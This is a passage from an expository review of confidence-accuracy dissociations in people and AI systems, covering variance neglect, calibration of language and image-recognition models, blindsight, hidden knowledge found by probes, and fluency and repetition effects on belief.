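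Both humans and monkeys answered faster and more confidently when the motion display was volatile, over a range where accuracy hardly fell. One proposed explanation is that the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a limit. When the evidence is noisier, the total fluctuates more and reaches the limit sooner. Strong motion normally makes the total rise quickly too, so an observer who doesn't allow for the volatility will take a quick result as a sign of strong evidence.

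That explanation doesn't fit every case. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón and colleagues), people averaged the angles of several striped patches. They answered more slowly when the displays were more variable, whereas the model predicts faster answers. The paper's explanation is that they overlooked the noise in their own averaging, which is another way of failing to allow for variability. So variance neglect may cover several mistakes that have the same effect on confidence.

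This explanation doesn't cover every case where confidence and accuracy diverge. In one experiment that Rahnev describes, people saw dots in three colours and had to pick the most common colour. They were less accurate but more confident when the counts were 98, 84 and 48 than when they were 98, 72 and 72. Perhaps they compared the most common colour with the other two together, and the low count of one made them more confident.

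### The same pattern in image-recognition networks

The positive-evidence account and variance neglect are hard to tell apart in people because nobody can directly observe the evidence a person uses. Researchers can observe it in an artificial neural network. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, tested three kinds of image-recognition network on judging the tilt of striped patterns. One task was a simplified version of Koizumi and colleagues' experiment. Shekhar and Rahnev trained 25 copies of each network for each task, then chose displays of three overall strengths on which the networks were right about 70% of the time.

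Confidence rose with overall strength for every kind of network and every task, while accuracy stayed the same. In these networks, a single output gives both the answer and the confidence in it, with no separate rule for confidence, as in a first-order account. Shekhar and Rahnev found that stronger displays moved the output values for the two answers farther apart and also increased the spread within each set. The same happens in the worked example above, where the centres and the standard deviation both double.

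Most of the networks had average confidence above 90%, far too high for 70% accuracy. But this general overconfidence didn't cause the effect, which remained after temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a network's raw outputs to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

The networks also showed the odd pattern that Maniscalco and colleagues had predicted, in two of the three tasks for each kind of network. This removes much of the support the pattern gave to the positive-evidence account. It doesn't prove that people work like the networks, and in one case they clearly don't, because the mixed colours that make people less confident made the networks more confident. People may use something in those displays, such as a visible sign of difficulty, that the networks couldn't use.

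Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023). They trained networks to classify images that varied in contrast and noise, and to predict whether each answer would be correct. Although the training rewarded accurate confidence, the networks were more confident about images with high contrast and high noise than about equally difficult ones with low contrast and low noise.

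Webb and colleagues argue that this is a sensible strategy for the images the networks learned from. When contrast varies a lot, an answer is usually more likely to be correct if contrast is high. If an experimenter adds just enough noise to cancel that benefit, confidence based on the usual connection will be too high.

If so, changing the training images should change the bias, and it did:

| What varied in the training images | Extra confidence for high contrast and high noise |
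|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | 5 percentage points |
| Contrast only | 27 percentage points |
| Noise only | Reversed |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | None |

When only noise varied, it best predicted accuracy, so the networks became less confident about noisier images. When contrast and noise always rose together, neither predicted accuracy, and the bias disappeared.

This is good evidence that training can create or remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about people, because Webb and colleagues chose the mixture of contrast and noise themselves. To apply their explanation to human vision, they would need to show that everyday scenes vary in a similar way. The explanation is partly compatible with variance neglect, since it covers why a system might learn to treat strong evidence as reliable, and variance neglect describes the mistake that follows when strong evidence is also noisy. Shekhar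 and Rahnev point out that stronger displays increased both the separation and the spread of the evidence in Webb and colleagues' networks too.

### Confidence carried over from other questions

People may also use similar thresholds for different conditions because they can't keep two sets apart. Rahnev calls this criterion attraction. In the worked example, the ideal thresholds are 1 for the weak condition and 2 for the strong one. If mixing the conditions moves the thresholds to 1.25 and 1.75, "sure" answers fall from 38% to 27% in the weak condition and rise from 38% to 44% in the strong one. In an experiment that mixed displays with low and high noise, Rahnev found a large difference in confidence although accuracy and response times were equal.

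Confidence can also carry over from one question to the next. *Confidence Leak* (Rahnev et al., 2015) found this even when the two questions came from different tasks. An easier question made people more confident about the next one but no more accurate. Later experiments found the same effect when people hadn't rated their confidence in the earlier question, so it isn't just a habit of repeating the same key press.

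### Do language models use one scale for easy and hard questions?

A language model would show variance neglect if it stated the same confidence in two conditions where the evidence looked equally strong but was less reliable in one. Few experiments come close to testing this, because most compare easy questions with hard ones, where accuracy also differs.

People are often overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants in a three-level task underestimated their chance of passing the first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chance of passing the harder levels.

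*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. They used six sets of questions, on subjects from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles, and asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

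The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. But these question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also created LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability.

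When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence for the harder questions, but not nearly enough.

The reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question much better than the chat models did. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose for each point that the best achievable probability fell. This slope would be 0 if confidence fell just as fast as that probability, and 1 if confidence didn't fall at all. It averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of almost exactly 1, was about 80% confident on average whether the question was easy or hard. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of only 0.05.

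The researchers had planned to score each LifeEval guess as right or wrong, but instead used the probability from the life tables, which removes the effect of luck. They also departed from their plan by keeping only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. That left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, so the result for that set is less certain than the one for LifeEval.

### Why a hard-easy effect isn't enough

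A hard-easy effect can arise even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a student gets 95% of easy questions right and 35% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. The student can't always tell which is which. Three-quarters of the easy questions look easy, but so do a quarter of the hard ones. The student therefore answers 80% of the easy-looking questions correctly and 50% of the hard-looking ones. If perfectly calibrated, the student will report 80% confidence when a question looks easy and 50% when it looks hard.

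On the easy questions, this student's average confidence is 72.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. On the hard questions, it is 57.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. This is regression to the mean. The student has only a noisy signal of how hard a question is, so the best estimate for any question lies closer to the overall average than the truth does.

Language models also seem to rate difficulty unreliably. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models tested on a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks were barely related to how often they succeeded.

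Michael and colleagues think that regression to the mean explains much of the hard-easy effect, but not all of the overconfidence. The student's errors in confidence on easy and hard questions cancel out. On LifeEval they don't, since the 11 models' average confidence was about 61% and their average real probability of being right was about 53%. A noisy sense of difficulty is also a less plausible explanation on LifeEval, because the question states how close the guess has to be. A model that is 80% confident whether the allowed margin is narrow or wide is failing to use information in the question.

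Still, average confidence on LifeEval was higher where accuracy was higher, so the result is neither variance neglect nor a confidence-accuracy dissociation in the sense used here. To distinguish variance neglect from a noisy sense of difficulty, researchers would need two conditions in which a model is equally accurate but the evidence is stronger and more variable in one. Variance neglect predicts higher average confidence in that condition. If a noisy sense of difficulty is the only problem, and it is equally noisy in both conditions, average confidence should be the same. Random noise in the ratings themselves wouldn't produce a difference either, because it averages out over many questions.

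Adding only noise would be an even clearer test. Confidence should fall less than accuracy if the cause is regression to the mean, but it could rise if the cause is variance neglect.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) comes closer to the first test. In this small pilot study, GPT-4.1 nano read invented medical cases and decided whether a patient's memory problems came from Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Some cases contained clues for both. When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease, adding conflicting clues cut accuracy from 100% to 44%, but confidence only from 85% to 73%. Each figure comes from only nine answers (three cases, each worded three ways). Because accuracy wasn't equal and confidence fell, the result looks more like the hard-easy effect than variance neglect. In cases that favoured neither diagnosis,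 confidence was about 70% with or without the conflicting clues.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models became more confident when they received more reliable evidence, though their answers didn't always become more accurate. This is a dissociation, but the models may simply have learned to sound surer when a source looks trustworthy. The experiments also strengthened the evidence for one answer rather than for two competing answers.

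The hard-easy effect is therefore well documented in language models, at least those from 2024 and 2025, but no evidence supports variance neglect as its cause. Image-recognition networks show that a trained system can neglect variance. LifeEval could provide a first test for language models. Guessing a very old person's age at death to within a year can be as easy as guessing a young person's to within ten years. If a model is more confident about the ten-year range when both guesses are equally likely to be right, it is judging by the width of the range and neglecting how much lifespans vary.

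## Can a person or a model know something without being confident of it?

In most of the experiments described so far, people became surer without becoming more accurate. People can also answer well while insisting that they are only guessing. The best-known case is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex) respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

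### D.B. and G.Y.

D.B. had a lesion in the right primary visual cortex, which handles the left half of the visual field, and reported seeing nothing on that side. In a 1974 study, Weiskrantz and colleagues asked D.B. to guess where a light had flashed there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that D.B.'s eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but D.B.'s finger-pointing matched it very clearly, especially for larger lights. D.B. could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

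G.Y. lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex (V1) after a traffic accident at the age of eight. As Phillips recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he walked into lamp-posts as a boy and later failed to report bright white spots across most of the right side of his visual field. But in forced-choice tests, where people have to pick an answer even if they think they saw nothing, he could identify the direction of a moving stimulus with nearly 100% accuracy in some conditions.

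Some signals from the eyes reach other visual areas without passing through V1, which probably makes blindsight possible. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 17 patients with V1 damage. All those with blindsight had an intact connection between a relay station deep in the brain and an area that processes motion.

Three things are easy to confuse with each other and with confidence:

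- Detection is telling whether anything appeared.
- Visual discrimination is telling what appeared, such as an X or an O. (It's unrelated to the discrimination of confidence, which is about separating right answers from wrong ones.)
- Awareness is the experience of seeing something, which researchers know about only through what people report.

All four can occur separately. Some patients feel that something moved without feeling which way. Someone who sees nothing could become confident in their guesses after learning that those guesses are usually right. Derrien and colleagues describe "blindsense", in which patients accurately report feeling that something is there but do no better than chance on forced-choice tests. Half of the patients in one study showed blindsense, though it remains disputed.

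### A threshold left over from healthy vision

Ko and Lau proposed in 2012 that blindsight is a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental processes. Damage to the visual cortex makes signals from the blind side much weaker. In their account, the brain doesn't update its estimate of how strong these signals normally are, so it judges them by a threshold that is now far too high.

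Suppose that before the damage, an empty display produces evidence centred on 0 and a flash produces evidence centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the person reports 93% of flashes. The damage then lowers the centre for flashes to 0.75 and shrinks both standard deviations to 0.5. If the threshold stays at 1.5, the person reports only 7% of flashes. But if they have to say which of two intervals contained a flash, they can pick the one with the stronger evidence and be right 86% of the time.

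The same mistake can make confidence uninformative. If the threshold for saying "sure" also dates from before the damage, almost all answers about the blind side will fall below it, and the person will call them guesses whether they are right or wrong.

However, a high threshold doesn't explain why d′ was lower than the forced-choice results predicted when G.Y. had to say whether a static stimulus was present. Since d′ corrects for where the threshold lies, a threshold that was merely too high shouldn't have lowered it, but an unstable one could have. In the example, if the threshold varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ for reporting flashes would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1, while the forced-choice results would stay the same. A brain with poor information about its own signals might well have trouble keeping its threshold steady. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection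 analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap between the two tasks in monkeys with V1 damage.

Webb and colleagues imitated the damage in their image-recognition networks by reducing first-layer activations to 1% of normal. The networks could still tell the images apart well, but their confidence fell and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers set the confidence-rating thresholds separately for the damaged and undamaged networks, so this loss of discrimination wasn't just caused by every rating falling below an old threshold. The networks had learned to estimate confidence from strong signals, and their method failed when the signals became weak. This supports the idea that blindsight could come from a failure to update, but it can't show that patients' brains fail in the same way.

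Ko and Lau's account may explain why patients say "I'm guessing," but it doesn't settle whether they consciously see anything. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau simply assume that thresholds and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience.

### Do blindsight patients see?

Phillips argues that blindsight patients do see consciously on their blind side, but very poorly. He thinks their experiences there are faint and quite unlike normal vision, and that they are too cautious to call these "seeing". The same explanation applies to old experiments in which people guessed the identity of dim or distant objects well above chance while complaining that they couldn't see them. Few people would now conclude that those observers had no visual experience at all.

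What patients report depends on the question. G.Y. reported much more on the blind side when asked about being "aware" of something than when asked about having "seen" it. Yoshida and Isa add that G.Y.'s bias towards saying "no" disappeared when G.Y. was told to guess when in doubt. Derrien and colleagues describe another patient who answered accurately only when she reported at least some awareness on a graded scale. Zeki and ffytche, in *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), found that G.Y.'s visual discrimination was correlated with awareness, although either could vary a lot while the other stayed the same.

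In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply with a 2011 study by Persaud and colleagues, who showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on the good side so that accuracy was equal on both sides. G.Y. still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. General caution can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both sides.

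G.Y. also bet money on the answers, and made high bets just as often on the blind side as on the good side. So if bets measure confidence, average confidence matched accuracy equally well on the two sides. But the bets discriminated less well between right and wrong answers on the blind side, and reported awareness also differed between the sides. G.Y. seemed to know that guesses about the blind side were often right, but not which guesses were right.

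Phillips replies that patients may set a separate, stricter threshold for the blind side because the experiences there are so different. But Michel and Lau point out that people normally find it hard to keep different thresholds for different locations. G.Y.'s reports of awareness also shifted within the blind side when experimenters changed the contrast or speed of a stimulus, without matching changes in accuracy. Phillips would have to explain why the threshold changed so selectively.

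Michel and Lau distinguish between a threshold for reporting and a threshold for perceiving. Paying people to say "no" changes only the threshold for reporting. But if the brain treats weak signals as noise, a person may experience nothing, however willing they are to report an experience. A high threshold of either kind would lead to the same answers from the patient, so signal detection theory alone can't settle the dispute.

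Reports of faint experiences don't settle the question either, since an experience may be too vague to explain an accurate answer. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient, S.L., who reported a brief glimpse of clearly distinguishable lines on 60.5% of trials. On those trials, S.L. judged the lines' orientation correctly only 53% of the time, no better than chance. Michel and Lau argue that patients can learn from such glimpses that something is there but not what it is.

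Another experiment, described by Derrien and colleagues, tested how flexibly G.Y. could use information from his blind side. He could respond correctly to a stimulus there without being aware of it, but performed at chance when the task was to give the opposite answer. This fits unconscious vision, though a very faint experience might also be hard to use in a more demanding task.

Training could provide better evidence. If patients have real but unfamiliar experiences, they should be able to learn which of their answers to trust. Michel and Lau note that G.Y. still couldn't do this after years with the condition and many experiments. However, G.Y.'s history is weak evidence about what training could do, because taking part in many experiments isn't the same as getting feedback on every rating. Webb and colleagues report that feedback about confidence can largely remove a gap between accuracy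 and the quality of confidence ratings in people with healthy vision. Even if training did improve a patient's confidence ratings, it wouldn't prove that the patient had been conscious of the stimuli all along. The brain might have updated its picture of its own signals, as Ko and Lau's account would allow.

Caution alone does not easily explain the matched comparison, but the comparison comes from one patient, G.Y., who also has a small lesion in another part of the brain. It is better evidence about confidence than about awareness, because whether or not G.Y. had faint experiences, information on the blind side guided accurate answers without giving G.Y. an equally good sense of which answers were right.

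### Informative confidence without accuracy

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported that people whose answers were no better than chance still tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which is the reverse of blindsight. The paper reanalysed eight experiments with 450 participants in total. Each participant memorized strings of letters without being told that the strings followed a set of rules, then judged whether 60 or 64 new strings followed the same rules and rated their confidence in each judgement from 50 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain).

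The researchers selected the 33 people who had a d′ of zero or below on the first three-quarters of the test, and analysed their answers in the last quarter. Their average d′ there was −0.06, which wasn't significantly different from zero. But they were right on 50% of the answers they had some confidence in and only 42% of those they called guesses. Confidence separated their right and wrong answers about as well as it did for 165 people who had done better than chance.

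In a first-order account, confidence can't be informative when d′ is zero. Yet someone who was right on only 42% of guesses could have reached 58% by reversing them all, so these people's confidence seems to have contained information they hadn't used to answer. Scott and colleagues suggest that an unconscious check for errors may have lowered confidence after wrong answers. They considered whether people had pressed the wrong key and noticed, but then the confident answers should have been at least as far above 50% as the guesses were below it, and they weren't.

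The main statistical worry is how the researchers selected the 33 people. Someone with a little real ability can score at chance through bad luck, and will tend to do better later. This regression to the mean occurred when Scott and colleagues first selected people by their scores on half of the test. The people they chose had a d′ of 0.20 in the other half, significantly above zero. It would not be surprising if people with some real ability also had informative confidence.

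Selecting people on three-quarters of the test was meant to solve this, and performance also tends to decline towards the end of this kind of test. But the researchers changed the cut-off after the first one had failed, and the new one left only 15 or 16 answers per person. The 95% confidence interval for the group's d′ ran from −0.29 to 0.18, so the group may still have had some ability. Simulations made it unlikely that the result came from an unstable threshold or from unequal variability in the evidence for the two kinds of string. The main result was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.028), and a new experiment with the cut-off fixed in advance would be much more convincing.

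### Answers that a language model never gives

Language models can also contain information that doesn't show in their answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. They used three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer to the model's list of answers if it hadn't come up.

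They then scored every answer in several ways, including the probability that the model would write the answer, the probability that it would write "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, and the output of a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions. To compare these scores, they counted the pairs of right and wrong answers in which each score ranked the right answer higher, much as AUROC does, but within a single question.

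The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the scores can differ. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
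| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers highest, although it scored even the best one below 50%. It discriminated well between correct and incorrect answers here, regardless of how well its scores were calibrated.

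Across all questions, the probe ordered a larger share of pairs correctly than the best score based on output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This information had limited practical use. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list.

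### Vision-language models that overlook what they see

In a vision-language model, an image-processing network called the vision encoder passes its output to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Researchers can therefore test whether the answers use all the information the encoder provides.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in one image that matches a point in another. Performance was good when they read the answers directly from the encoders, but the complete models did much worse, often close to chance.

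Fu and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the complete models and got about the same accuracy as from the encoders alone, so the visual information hadn't been lost on the way. Adjusting the prompts helped only a little. Training the language model further helped more than further training the encoder or the connection between them. The main problem was therefore how the language model used the visual information. Its multiple-choice answers also resembled those it gave without seeing the image.

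Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models often attended to the relevant part of an image even when they answered wrongly. Highlighting that part made several families of models more accurate without further training. This causal test is useful because it shows that a signal already inside the model can improve the answer if the model is made to rely on it.

### Why a probe may find information that a model doesn't use

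A probe will use any pattern in the activations that improves its predictions, even one that has no effect on the model's answers. A photograph of a cat contains enough information for a classifier to recognize the cat, but the camera that took it doesn't know the photograph shows a cat.

Sometimes a model computes information too late to use it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that a vision-language model must recognize the person in a photograph before it can recall facts about them. If recognition happens only in the later layers, the earlier layers that normally look up facts have already run. A probe on a late layer could still find the person's identity.

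The information may also be in a form the model can't use. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a combined model can fail to recognize a concept that its vision and language parts each represent, if the concept didn't appear in the data used to train them together.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting the model's uncertainty instead of its knowledge of the facts. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing answers to the same question, because a general sense that a question is hard can't show which answer is right. But they added correct answers from a database, and if these tended to be worded differently from the model's own, the probe might have responded partly to the wording.

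Webb and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a decoder, which works like a probe, on the combined activations of all layers in their image-recognition networks. The results suggested that the networks used different evidence for their answers and their confidence. This was misleading, because in the layer just before the output, both depended on essentially the same signal.

Steering gives stronger evidence. Gekhman and colleagues cite studies in which steering made models correctly answer questions they had previously failed. This shows that activations can be used to improve answers, but not that the model can use every fact a probe finds.

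Researchers can also test what a model has stored without using probes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the text just before it in the article. By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

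The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it. Still, the results show that models can often produce a fact in one setting and not in another. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of the "hidden" knowledge found by probes may be of this kind. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a simpler test that gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and compares the result with what happens when the model is given first tokens of wrong answers that seemed equally likely.

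### How close is this to blindsight?

Both G.Y. and the language models had information that their reports didn't fully reflect. The closest parallel to G.Y. is Gemma's score for "True" when it was asked whether an answer was correct. The score was equally high for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", although Gemma's activations contained enough information to tell them apart.

Models with hidden knowledge differ from G.Y., who answered accurately but couldn't tell which answers to trust. These models give wrong answers and often don't produce the right one at all, which looks more like having a word on the tip of the tongue. The studies of vision-language models and of recall measured mainly accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence was low when the knowledge failed to appear, and a model may well be confident in its wrong answer.

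Language models have no established counterpart to the loss of awareness in blindsight. A probe may find information in a model that its answer doesn't reflect, but this isn't evidence that the model was ever aware of anything, or that it lost that awareness. The lesion has no counterpart either, since language models fail to use some of their information without any damage. No evidence yet supports Ko and Lau's mechanism in language models. Webb and colleagues showed that it can occur in a trained system by damaging neural networks, but those networks classified images and had a separate output trained to predict whether each answer was right.

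Researchers could try the same experiment on a language model by weakening the activations in its early layers without retraining it, then giving it easier questions until it was as accurate as before. If its confidence became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, the model would show the main feature of G.Y.'s bets. If retraining it only to judge its answers then restored that ability, the result would support the idea that the model had been judging weak signals by an outdated standard.

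## Does ease of processing pass for knowledge?

The blindsight patient G.Y. answered many questions correctly without knowing which of his answers to trust. People can also feel sure of something they don't know, because it comes to mind easily. *Americans recognize 'past presidents' who never were, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a survey in which about 71% of Americans were fairly certain that Alexander Hamilton had been president. Hamilton was never president, but his face is on the ten-dollar bill. People were more confident about him than they were about six or so of the real presidents.

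In psychology, fluency is the ease with which someone perceives, recalls or processes something. Psychologists have proposed that people use it as a cue, or indirect evidence, when they judge how likely they are to be right.

### A useful cue that something else can produce

Answers that people know well usually come to mind quickly, so it makes sense to trust a quick answer more than a slow one. Suppose someone answers 100 quiz questions, 60 quickly and 40 slowly. Of the quick answers, 54 are right (90%), and of the slow ones, 16 are right (40%). If this person reports 90% confidence in quick answers and 40% in slow ones, they are perfectly calibrated.

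Suppose an experimenter speeds up 20 of the slow answers without changing them. Eight of those 20 are right. The person still gets 70 questions right, but now reports 90% confidence in 80 answers, and their average confidence rises from 70% to 80%. Their rule of trusting quick answers more had worked well, but it now makes them overconfident because something other than knowledge made some answers come quickly.

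Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, tested this with general-knowledge questions, such as what Buffalo Bill's last name was. Before the test, people read a list of words that included the right answer to some questions (Cody) and a related wrong answer to others (Hickok would be an example). Having read an answer made people more likely to give it, quicker to give it and more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Koriat (2008) cites this result alongside several others in which people were more confident in answers that came to them faster, whether or not the answers were correct.

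Speed may not be the only cue that raises confidence. When people answer the same trivia questions several times without learning the right answers, they become faster and more confident but no more accurate. In a statistical analysis of two such experiments, the extra confidence came from giving the same answer as before, and speed contributed nothing once repetition was accounted for. People may remember their earlier answer and treat it as support for the new one. Someone in Kelley and Lindsay's experiment could likewise have half-remembered seeing "Hickok" somewhere, which isn't quite the same as finding it easy to recall.

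Ease of retrieval can also predict some kinds of later recall better than others. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) point out that what people retrieve easily now, they will very often retrieve easily later, but the researchers also looked for exceptions. In one experiment, participants answered trivia questions and predicted whether they would later recall each answer without seeing the question again. They expected to recall their quickest answers best, but they recalled more of the answers that had taken longer, probably because the extra effort made the moment more memorable.

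### Large print

Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, changed only the size of the print. Twenty students studied words for five seconds each, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type. After each word, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they would recall it later. After about five minutes of listing US states, they wrote down all the words they could remember. Their average rating was 60.8 for large words and 48.6 for small ones, but they recalled both about equally well.

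In a second experiment, 28 students went through the procedure twice, with different words each time. After the first test, they lowered their predictions from 47 to 32 on average, closer to the 21% or so that they recalled. But they still gave higher ratings to large words, even though size made almost no difference to recall. Over both rounds, they predicted 42.7 for large words and 36.3 for small ones, and recalled 21.2% of the large words and 21.1% of the small. The effect also persisted after an explicit warning that print size has little influence on memory.

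Rhodes and Castel thought that large words seem more memorable because they are easier to read. To test this, they made the large words harder to read, and people no longer rated them as more memorable than small ones. Blake and Castel (2018) explain that words in alternating capitals, such as "hElLo", are awkward to read at any size.

Another possibility is that people believe large print is easier to remember. In *The Font-Size Effect on Judgments of Learning*, Mueller, Dunlosky and colleagues (2014) found that people took no longer to recognize or study small words than large ones. People also predicted they would remember large words better when they hadn't yet seen the word and knew only its size, so ease of reading can't explain that result. In *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning* (2018), Yang, Huang and Shanks replied with a more sensitive test, in which words gradually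 became visible. People identified large words sooner, and this difference in speed partly accounted for their higher predictions.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent. The experiment on unseen words shows that beliefs are enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that ease adds nothing when people do see the word. Later research suggests that large print helps memory slightly, so a small part of the extra confidence may be justified. Print size is a good example of confidence rising much more than accuracy, but it doesn't clearly show that ease is the cause.

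The effect disappears if people wait before predicting, according to Blake and Castel, perhaps because they can then try to recall the word and see how easily it comes. Rhodes and Castel found that the effect changed when people had better information, such as whether the words in a pair were related in meaning.

### Hard print and clear thinking

If easy reading makes people too confident, hard reading might make them more careful. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball seems to cost 10 cents when it costs 5. Students who read the puzzles in a faint, hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes.

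This famous result hasn't replicated. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with data from 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 participants in total. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but didn't help them solve the puzzles. The fonts also didn't help any subgroup the researchers examined, such as people with higher scores on ability tests.

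Another well-known result about ease is in doubt. In the early 1990s, Schwarz and colleagues reported that people who had to list 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who listed six, presumably because the last few examples were hard to find. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021) argues that publication bias could explain all of the roughly 200 significant results of this kind. The only replication that journal reviewers approved in advance found no support for the effect.

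Neither failure is direct evidence against the research on confidence. A hard font could lower people's confidence without improving their reasoning, and rating one's own personality is quite different from judging whether an answer is correct. But the failures are good reasons to give more weight to large, preregistered experiments, and the best of those are about repetition.

### Repeated statements

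People tend to believe a statement more when they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured it over a month in a registered report, a study whose design a journal reviews before data collection. They used 128 trivia statements that people in a pilot study had found hard to judge, half of them true ("The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella") and half false (a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years).

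The 567 participants first sorted 64 of the statements by topic. They then rated a mix of old and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and repeated this with different statements after a day, a week and a month.

| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
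| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

About 85% of participants gave higher average ratings to the repeated statements. These ratings measure belief in a statement, which isn't quite the same as confidence in one's own answer. Someone who still thinks a statement is false after reading it twice, but less firmly, has become less confident in that answer. But participants rated new statements near the midpoint of the scale, so repeating a false statement typically moved them from uncertainty towards the wrong answer.

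In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises belief by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Repetition therefore makes people more likely to believe what they read, but it doesn't clearly help them tell true statements from false ones.

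Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times. Belief kept rising with repetition, but the increases got smaller, and the largest came from the second exposure.

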